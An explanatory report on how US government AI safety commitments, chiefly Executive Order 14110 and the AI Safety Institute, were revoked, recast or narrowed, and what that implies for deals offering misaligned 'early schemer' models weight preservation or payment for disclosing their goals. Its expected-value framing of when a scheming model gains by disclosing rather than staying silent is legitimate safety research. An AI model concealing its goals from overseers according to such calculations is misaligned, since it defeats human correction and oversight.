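# Reversals of government AI safety commitments, and what they imply for guarantees to AI systems

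## Government commitments on AI safety and why their durability matters

Government commitments on AI safety are promises by a state to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, for instance by testing frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) before companies release them, or by funding a public institute to study them. The United States and the United Kingdom made a number of these commitments from 2023 onwards. By late 2026 they had revoked, renamed or narrowed many of them, sometimes after an election and sometimes under the same leaders. How long such commitments last matters for AI policy. It also matters because some researchers want to make promises to AI systems themselves, and the value of those promises depends on how likely they are to be kept.

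A developer might suspect that one of its models is misaligned, meaning that the model's goals conflict with those the developer intended. If testing had not settled the matter, the developer could offer to keep the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it) for 20 years if the model disclosed its real goals. It could also promise to run the model again later or pay it, perhaps by giving money to a cause the model favours. This simplifies a bargain that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes. If a government guaranteed the offer, or made it in its own name, would the model have better grounds for believing it?

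*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does. That is enough here, since the offer works if it changes how the model behaves. Saying that a model "believes" a promise therefore need not imply anything about its inner life.

The nearest existing promise comes from a company, Anthropic. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it undertook to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, but does not commit to acting on the answers, and it offers them no payment. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* doubted that any company could guarantee the long-term treatment of old models, because nobody knows which companies will still have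 the power to provide it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that enforcing broad and lasting human compliance may require governments, though it judges more government involvement intractable for now. States outlive most firms and can compel other people to act, but a state with the power to enforce such a promise could also break it.

### Why a late payment invites breach

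A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe the promisor will keep even when keeping it goes against the promisor's interests. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, explains why such commitments are difficult. At time 0, A promises B a reward. At time 1, B does what A asked. At time 2 the reward falls due, but A already has what A wanted and so has a clear incentive to withhold it. B can foresee this at time 0 and so does nothing at time 1, and both lose a bargain that would have benefited them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list this kind of problem among those that can prevent mutual gains between humans and AI systems.

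In the running example, time 1 is the afternoon when the model describes its goals, and time 2 may be 20 years later. The model cannot take the disclosure back. From then on, keeping the promise only burdens the developer, which has to store the weights, make the payment, and accept the risk of running a system that everyone now knows to be misaligned.

The length of the wait matters a good deal. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *h* that somebody breaks the promise. The chance that it survives 20 years is (1 − *h*)^20:

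| Yearly chance of breach | Chance the promise survives 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

Suppose the whole reward arrives after 20 years and is worth *V* to the model, silence is worth *S*, and the yearly risk of a breach is *h*. Disclosure is the better choice for the model only when (1 − *h*)^20 × *V* is greater than *S*. At a 5% yearly risk, the reward has to be worth nearly three times as much as silence. A constant *h* is a simplification, since real breaches probably cluster around elections and budget crises.

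The model also has to act on its own estimate of these odds, which may be lower than the true ones. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a sincere offer of half of all future resources. It supposes a 50% chance that humans follow through, then halves the figure again because an AI has trouble trusting the evidence it sees, which reduces the offer's expected value to one eighth of all future resources. The second discount is well founded, because developers control most of what a model sees, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood Research on their special incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. A government guarantee could make humans more likely to follow through and still leave the model unable to tell whether the guarantee is real.

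Lenders to kings faced the same problem. The usual explanation for why kings repaid is reputation, since a king who defaults will find it hard to borrow again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, accept that reputation helps, but argue that a king whose survival is at stake in a war puts little value on loans he might want years later. The English Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. Medieval rulers also tended to repudiate their debts when they found a more plentiful source of funds. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

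That last pattern fits a superseded model uncomfortably well. Once a newer model can do the work, the developer has little use for the old one's cooperation and little to lose by breaking a promise to it, except for what newer models infer from the record. Mohseni takes a related idea from the theory of conflict, that when one side is gaining strength, the other has little reason to believe the rising side will honour the present bargain later. Mohseni applies this to AI systems gaining on humans. Between a developer and one ageing model, the developer is the side gaining strength, because the model's bargaining power probably peaks just before it discloses.

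North and Weingast argue that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the English Crown a more credible borrower. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to alter the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the people who owned wealth. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. However, *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that requiring more bodies to consent to a change makes a government more credible only under some patterns of partisan interest. This is a serious qualification for the running example, because England's creditors already had allies in Parliament, while a misaligned AI would have to find allies in whatever body could block a change.

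### What it takes to undo each instrument

A government can give its word in many forms. The list below runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

1. **Speech:** a minister or president can contradict it the next day.
2. **Voluntary pledge:** whoever made it can rewrite or drop it, at a cost in reputation.
3. **Agency agreement:** either side can usually end it on notice or let it lapse.
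4. **Executive order:** a later US president can revoke it alone, with a signature.
5. **Regulation:** the agency must go through a public procedure to repeal it, unless the legislature steps in.
6. **Statute:** it takes a later law or a court ruling.
7. **Contract:** a government can break it, but may then owe damages to a party able to sue.
8. **Treaty:** a state must withdraw formally, and other states may retaliate.
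9. **Constitution:** it normally takes an amendment, with a larger majority than an ordinary law needs.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, is the best guide to the American entries. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* quotes its November 2016 advice that a president can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders and have agencies withdraw guidance, but cannot repeal a statute alone. The Congressional Research Service also recounts how presidents reversed one policy on union membership three times. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they had no legal duty to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. The law firm K&L Gates reported in *Rollbacks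 and Repeals* (2024) that Joe Biden reversed 62 of Donald Trump's 219 orders in his first 100 days, and that Trump had already announced plans to revoke Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Regulations are harder to reverse. An agency that wants to repeal one must generally publish a proposal, take comments and issue a new final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?*. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* explains that Congress can void recent rules faster, by a simple majority in both houses with the president's signature, if a member files the resolution within 60 days of continuous session after the agency submits the rule.

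The upper part of the list is only roughly in order. The Paris climate agreement binds states under international law, yet Trump withdrew the United States from it by executive order, according to RFA's analysis of his first-day orders. Obama had joined without a Senate vote. A treaty that one person can withdraw a country from may be weaker than a statute. A contract protects only a party with standing, the legal right to bring a case to court. Redwood Research points out that AI systems are not legal persons and cannot rely directly on the courts to enforce a contract, so someone else would have to hold the contractual right on the model's behalf. Even constitutional protections can be removed. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law declares some articles unchangeable, but Sánchez-Cuenca observes that a determined majority could amend Article 79 itself.

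He also argues that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break make it hard to enter into. A sympathetic official could promise a misaligned AI 20 years of storage in a press release tomorrow, but a promise made that easily can usually be withdrawn just as easily. It is much harder to imagine a legislature putting the same promise into a statute.

### Revocation, recasting and attrition

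The ranking measures how well a commitment is protected against revocation, meaning formal cancellation. Governments can also back out of commitments through recasting or attrition. In recasting, a government keeps a body or programme but changes its name, task or priorities, as the British government did in February 2025 when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. In attrition, a body is never formally cancelled but weakens as it loses staff, money, leadership or permission to publish.

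The 20-year promise could fail in any of these ways. A minister might revoke it by announcing that the state will no longer store the weights. The office that looks after them might acquire a new national security mandate and keep the files as evidence, with no intention of running the model. Or the office might lose its budget and engineers until nobody is left who knows how to load a 15-year-old model onto current hardware. In that last case the promise would still be in force on paper, and outsiders might not notice the failure for years.

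Putting a commitment in statute only partly protects it from reversal. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 committed the US government to a balanced budget by 1991, with automatic spending cuts to enforce it. According to Sánchez-Cuenca, Congress had exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts, it changed the schedule in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

### A new government and a change of mind

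It also matters whether the government that made a commitment breaks it or a successor does. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, distinguishes two problems that people often conflate. The first is the credibility problem, in which a single government's preferences change over time. He takes an example from the economists Kydland and Prescott, in which a government vows never to build flood defences on a flood plain so that nobody will build houses there. People build anyway, expecting the government to give in, and once the houses are up it does prefer to protect them. The second is political uncertainty, in which a government expects to be replaced by rivals with different preferences, who may undo its work.

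The 20 years in the running example would include five US presidential elections, and each could bring in people who never made the promise and may have campaigned against those who did. The officials who made the offer could also regret it much sooner, even the morning after the disclosure, when they learn what the model's goals are.

The remedies also differ. An American statute gives good protection against a new president who lacks the votes in Congress. A statute gives much less protection against a government that controls the legislature, as British governments normally do. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Sánchez-Cuenca quotes, argued that a governing party in a parliamentary system can renege on its own agreements and cannot bind its successors. In Britain, then, the difference in durability between a ministerial decision and a statute is smaller than the ranking implies.

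Governments sometimes limit their own future choices, usually by handing decisions to an independent agency. Gilardi measured the formal independence of 106 regulators in 17 European countries. Those overseeing utilities were on average about twice as independent as those in social fields such as food safety, which fits his argument that governments bind themselves where they need private investors. Investors cannot move a power station if the rules change, so they will not build one without some assurance. A model that has disclosed its goals is in the same position, because it cannot take the disclosure back. But it is unclear whether any government would want the disclosure as much as it wants electricity, and a later government may take away the agency's independence.

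### Promises about AI and promises to AI

The AI safety commitments that the American and British governments have reversed so far were all promises officials made about AI to the public, to firms or to other states. A guarantee to an AI system is a promise meant to benefit the AI itself. The reversals are therefore only an analogy for how such a guarantee might fare, and they could make it seem either more or less durable than it would be.

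The reversals may understate the risk that governments would break guarantees to AI systems. Voters can punish a government that breaks its word, firms can sue or lobby, and foreign states can retaliate, but an AI stored as weights on a drive can do none of this. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that people may not care whether an AI loses its property, may not fear that they will be next, and may see little future trade to protect. Concern for the owner, fear of being next, and the prospect of future trade have helped to keep human property safe.

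These reversals may make the prospects for guarantees to AI systems look worse than they are. The commitments that governments abandoned were mostly broad policies that affected an industry's interests, whereas storing one model costs little and obstructs no one. An incoming minister might never hear of a commitment to do so. But an obscure commitment can still erode gradually, and it would stop being obscure once somebody had to approve the payment or switch the model back on.

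## The US executive order on AI safety, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It was his administration's main policy on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, so it lasted just under 15 months. Some of the measures agencies had taken under the order outlasted it. How long each measure lasted depended largely on what support it had besides the order.

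### What developers had to report

Most of the order instructed officials, but section 4.2 also applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples was a model that could evade human control through deception, as people fear a misaligned AI might.

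These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, that included any tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities, copy itself or help people make biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

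The order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines sat in one data centre with fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of that speed.

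The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The Act allows the president to demand whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Congress had therefore allowed presidents to demand such reports from AI companies but did not require them to.

### How far the work had got by January 2025

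The order gave agencies dozens of tasks, most with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, and the Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their own use of AI.

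Officials met the early deadlines narrowly. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, on its deadline, the 150th day after the order. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every action assigned to them since the order, the law firm Akin (2024) reported. This was the administration's assessment of its own work, and the order had asked for some measures only as proposals or recommendations.

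The survey was finished once it had collected its information, but the reporting duty was meant to last, as the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, proposed a regulation to make the reports regular. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the regulation as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence.

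The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would notify BIS every quarter of relevant work they had done or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds could stop reporting only after filing seven quarterly statements that nothing had changed.

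Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS did not issue a final rule in the little over three months before the change of president. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS kept the legal power to collect them under an older order, 13603. His Commerce Department could still have finished the rule.

The bureau apparently neither finished nor withdrew the reporting rule, at least at first. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the bureau's agenda that September, which still listed the rule at the "final rule stage". This is weak evidence that anyone meant to issue it, because agencies can carry old entries forward. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary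 of the department's 2026 agenda, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not show what happened to the rule.

### The reversal, step by step

Trump revoked Order 14110 with Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled a list of 78 of his predecessor's actions. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The reasons given in the opening section for the whole list are diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", with no mention of AI.

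The same order required the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the revocation as nullifying Biden's order without addressing the agency actions under it. That is slightly too strong given the review, but the OMB memoranda did stay in place for the time being.

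On 23 January Trump signed Order 14179, which dealt specifically with AI. According to its text in the Federal Register (2025), it "revokes certain existing AI policies", although Trump had already revoked Order 14110 three days earlier. It required the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, within the limits of existing law. Where that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the rules allowed in the meantime.

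Order 14179 also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on buying AI, *M-24-18* (2024). On 3 April 2025, after 70 days, OMB issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. A second memorandum, M-25-22, covered procurement. Biden's rules for agencies stayed in effect for 73 days after the order that called for them was revoked.

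### What ended and what survived

| Measure | What happened to it | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110's instructions to agencies | Ended on 20 January 2025 | The president's signature |
| White House AI Council created by the order | Lost its legal basis the same day | Order 14110 |
| Commerce's survey of developers | BIS had already collected the answers | Defense Production Act, which permits such surveys |
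| Commerce's proposed reporting rule | Not final; still on the agenda in September 2025 | Defense Production Act, which permits such rules |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB rewrote it in April 2025 | Two statutes and Order 14110 |
| Guidance on buying AI | OMB rewrote it in April 2025 | Statute and M-24-10 |
| Public inventories of agencies' AI uses | Survived | Statute and an order from Trump's first term |

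The US institute, Commerce's testing body, also outlived the order, though under a different name and with a different task.

A statutory basis did not always protect a measure. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which leaves the decision to the president, so a new president could drop it. The inventories of AI systems that agencies use had firmer support, because the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires agencies to publish them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites that Act and requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. A promise to an AI system would be as vulnerable as the reporting duty if it relied on a law that allowed the government to store old weights but did not require it to.

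Regulations were harder to revoke than the order, but no more durable in practice. Five days before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It was a regulation under a 2018 export control law, so Trump could not cancel it with a signature alone. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule.

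A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. It also found that the announcement counted as a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. But exporters had spent the year without having to meet the Diffusion Rule's requirements. An agency can get most of the effect of repealing a regulation by not enforcing it, even though the text stays in place until the agency follows the repeal procedure.

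### The old and new risk-management duties

M-24-10 set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. Order 14110 had already listed many of these practices. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies, a lobbying consultancy, summarises high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, employment, or health and safety.

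| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Data quality | Agencies assess it | Agencies assess it as part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Agencies assess and mitigate unequal impacts | No separate duty; the impact assessment considers civil rights and privacy |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public |
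| Notice | Agencies tell people about the use of AI | No separate duty to notify individuals |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required | Required |
| Human review | Human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions | Human oversight, with timely remedies or appeals |
| Failure to comply | Agency stops using the system | Agency suspends the system until it complies |
| Waivers | Available | Available |

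Most of the list carried over. *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*, a newsletter article for lawyers, calls the new practices a "full suite of safeguards". The clearest losses were the separate duties on discrimination and on notice. The National Law Review lists waivers among the key differences in the new memoranda, but the old memorandum, M-24-10, also had what the Federation of American Scientists describes as "clear waiver processes". The Federation finds similar elements in the two documents and sees the main change as a more flexible approach that leaves more to each agency. If so, the table probably understates the difference, since one agency can now apply the same duty much more strictly than another.

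This continuity offers limited reassurance because both memoranda cover only the government's own use of AI. Order 14110 addressed dangerous frontier models through its reporting duty, which the new administration did not replace in April 2025. (Trump returned to pre-release testing in 2026 with Order 14409.) The safeguards OMB kept protect people such as a veteran whose benefits claim goes through an algorithm, but they would not require a developer to tell the government that its newest model had learned to deceive its testers.

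### Why nobody could sue to keep the order

Orders 14110, 14148 and 14179 all end with the same standard clause. It states that the order does not "create any right or benefit" that someone could enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. The clause covers both substantive and procedural rights, and enforcement "at law or in equity".

A substantive right is a right to an outcome, such as having Commerce collect red-teaming results from developers. A procedural right is a right to a step in the process, such as a consultation before the policy changes. "At law or in equity" refers to the two traditional kinds of court remedy, roughly money and an order to do or stop doing something. So Order 14110 gave none of these rights or remedies to a biosecurity researcher who had counted on the government seeing those test results, or to a company that had spent money preparing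 to comply.

Even without the clause, a president may revoke a predecessor's order, so a court would have had little basis for keeping this one in force. The clause also does not affect rights that come from other sources. For example, if BIS had finalized the reporting rule, someone harmed by its repeal might have challenged the repeal under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. GAO's Diffusion Rule decision describes the test that the federal appeals court in Washington uses for such cases. The agency must have completed its decision-making, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A proposal that never became a rule would be unlikely to meet this test.

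The same clause also limits those who wanted a faster reversal. Order 14179 directed agencies to find and undo Biden-era measures, but no company could have used the order to sue an agency for acting too slowly.

If a president used an executive order of the usual form to promise 20 years' storage for a model that discloses its goals, a clause at the end would prevent anyone from enforcing the promise, including the model or a human trustee acting for it. Leaving the clause out would be unusual, and the next president could still revoke the order.

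### The case for revocation and the replies to it

Trump gave his reasons in the two January orders. Order 14179 describes the earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The first reason concerns cost and speed, while the second concerns content and connects with Order 14148's attack on diversity programmes. Order 14110 had made equity and civil rights one of its eight principles and had drawn on Order 14091, Biden's 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in the same list as Order 14110. The complaint about diversity policy therefore applied to part of the AI order, but it had no obvious bearing on reports about biological weapons or the security of model weights.

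Defenders of Order 14110 can largely use its text to answer the charge that it hindered innovation. The order discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI and called for more AI research, more competition and easier recruitment of foreign talent. It mainly required developers to provide information. BIS argued that the reporting rule was needed because the military had to know which models were safe and secure enough to build into its equipment, a reason the new administration might have been expected to like. The strongest reply may be M-25-21, since an administration that thought testing, impact assessments and human review were serious obstacles would hardly have required them again within three months.

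Those who revoked the order still have a reasonable point about where it was heading. Section 4.3 required officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". A company could fairly see quarterly reports as the start of heavier regulation. That doesn't settle whether such regulation would have been good policy, and so little of it was in force by January 2025 that there is almost no evidence on what it would have cost. But the revocation left a gap. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* notes that, apart from the order, Washington had struggled to advance AI legislation.

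### A Trump order that Biden kept

Presidents sometimes keep their predecessors' work on AI. Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. The later one, Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. It was an obvious candidate for reversal because Trump signed it after losing the election. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders early in his own term but left this one in force.

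Biden's Order 14110 also built on two orders that Trump signed late in his first term. It made each agency's new chief AI officer responsible for duties set out in Order 13960, and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to update or replace the original instructions for agencies' AI inventories. The other Trump order, Order 13984, was signed the day before he left office and concerned foreign hackers' use of American cloud computing. Order 14110 extended that work by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained powerful models. OMB again cited Order 13960 as a basis when it rewrote its AI guidance for Trump in 2025.

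Congress did not put the inventories into statute until December 2022, so the statute may explain their survival only after that date. For almost two years before then, Biden could have revoked Order 13960, but he left it in place. The order cost little and applied to the government's own offices, and neither party had much reason to campaign against software inventories.

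## The US AI Safety Institute and its changes of name and task

The institute is a small testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Donald Trump's officials kept the institute and signed testing agreements with three more companies in May 2026, but the next month they reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

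### Founding and first agreements

Joe Biden's 2023 Order 14110 gave NIST a good deal of work on testing AI, including the red-teaming guidelines, but did not name a new institute. The Commerce Department created one to do the work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the institute to the order, though it came from the order only indirectly. Commerce did not need a new law because a department can generally rearrange its own offices, which also meant that a later secretary could rearrange them again.

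On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST announced a consortium to support the institute. Companies, universities and other organisations joined to help develop ways of measuring AI safety. The consortium's members began work in January 2024, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Membership grew from about 200 partners to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

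In March 2024, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she aimed to reduce the risks of AI models and develop watermarks that let people tell AI-made content from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute also worked with allied governments, partly so that companies would face similar conditions in different countries.

In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. The agreements let government staff examine the companies' models before and after release, access that the reporting duty in Order 14110 did not give them. But both companies signed voluntarily, and no law required them to continue.

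### What the June 2025 statement changed

The institute kept its original name for 134 days after Trump revoked Order 14110. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was an odd charge against the institute, which had no power to regulate and tested models only by agreement.

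The statement also listed the new centre's tasks. The table compares them with the institute's earlier work as Nextgov describes it.

| Area of work | Under Kelly | In the June 2025 statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Guidance | How to reduce the risks of AI | How to measure and improve the security of AI, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with a narrower subject |
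| Risks to examine | Risks of AI models generally | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Watermarking | A main aim | No mention | Dropped |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Redirected |
| International standards | Similar conditions for companies across countries | American dominance | Redirected |
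| Adversaries' AI systems | Not among the aims described | Checks for backdoors, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence | Added |
| Global competition in AI | Not among the aims described | Regular assessment | Added |
| Relations with industry | Testing partner | Main point of contact in the US government | Expanded |

Most of the technical work continued, and the centre stayed within NIST. Its dealings with other countries changed most. It had worked with allied governments on AI safety, but now had instructions to resist their rules.

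The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. That alone need not change what testers do. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is the same whether it is classed as safety or security. But the two words differ somewhat in scope. The statement mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, although an American company could just as easily build a misaligned AI unintentionally. Nothing in the statement's list of risks called for CAISI to test American models for deception, but it could still have done so, because the list gave only examples and the statement elsewhere mentioned threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

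CAISI kept testing models and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely, although Axios reported that observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development. It also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. These reports suited its new mission because they found security weaknesses in a foreign rival's systems.

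### More agreements in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

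Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, which can make the tests more informative. When an ordinary commercial model refuses a request for help with a pathogen, the tester learns only that the refusal worked that time, not how much relevant knowledge the model contains or what a thief could do with it after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies could also take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The 2025 statement had covered only unclassified evaluations led by CAISI, so by May 2026 the institute was moving closer to the security agencies.

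Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The testing arrangements remained in place.

### The consortium's new name

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its remit to include innovation, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

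NIST expected much of the earlier work to continue, and its six planned task groups partly support this. One would restart the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. Another would study bias, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The others would deal with testing, measurement, risk and documentation. But NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had been largely idle. FedScoop had heard little of it for some time before the announcement, and NIST had never published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. That secrecy began under Biden, so the consortium is poor evidence that Trump's officials made an open body secretive.

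The amended consortium agreement puts new limits on what members may say publicly. A member may describe its part in the consortium only in a short text that NIST supplies. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Part of the purpose is probably to stop companies from using membership as an endorsement, since the approved text disclaims any endorsement of products. But the limits are broader than that purpose requires. A university that thought the consortium was neglecting an important danger would have trouble saying so publicly while it remained a member.

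### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him almost at once. Accounts of what happened differ. Axios wrote that officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he had been asked to resign. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when Commerce picked someone else. Earlier that year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns's time at Anthropic may have counted against him, but the timing does not prove it.

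His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce confirmed his departure on 20 July, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman was still acting head that November.

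Fall may never have had full control of the institute. Around April, the month Burns left and Fall arrived, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

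### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier to create a voluntary system for testing frontier models. CAISI would keep testing models for the government during the pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible for the pause.

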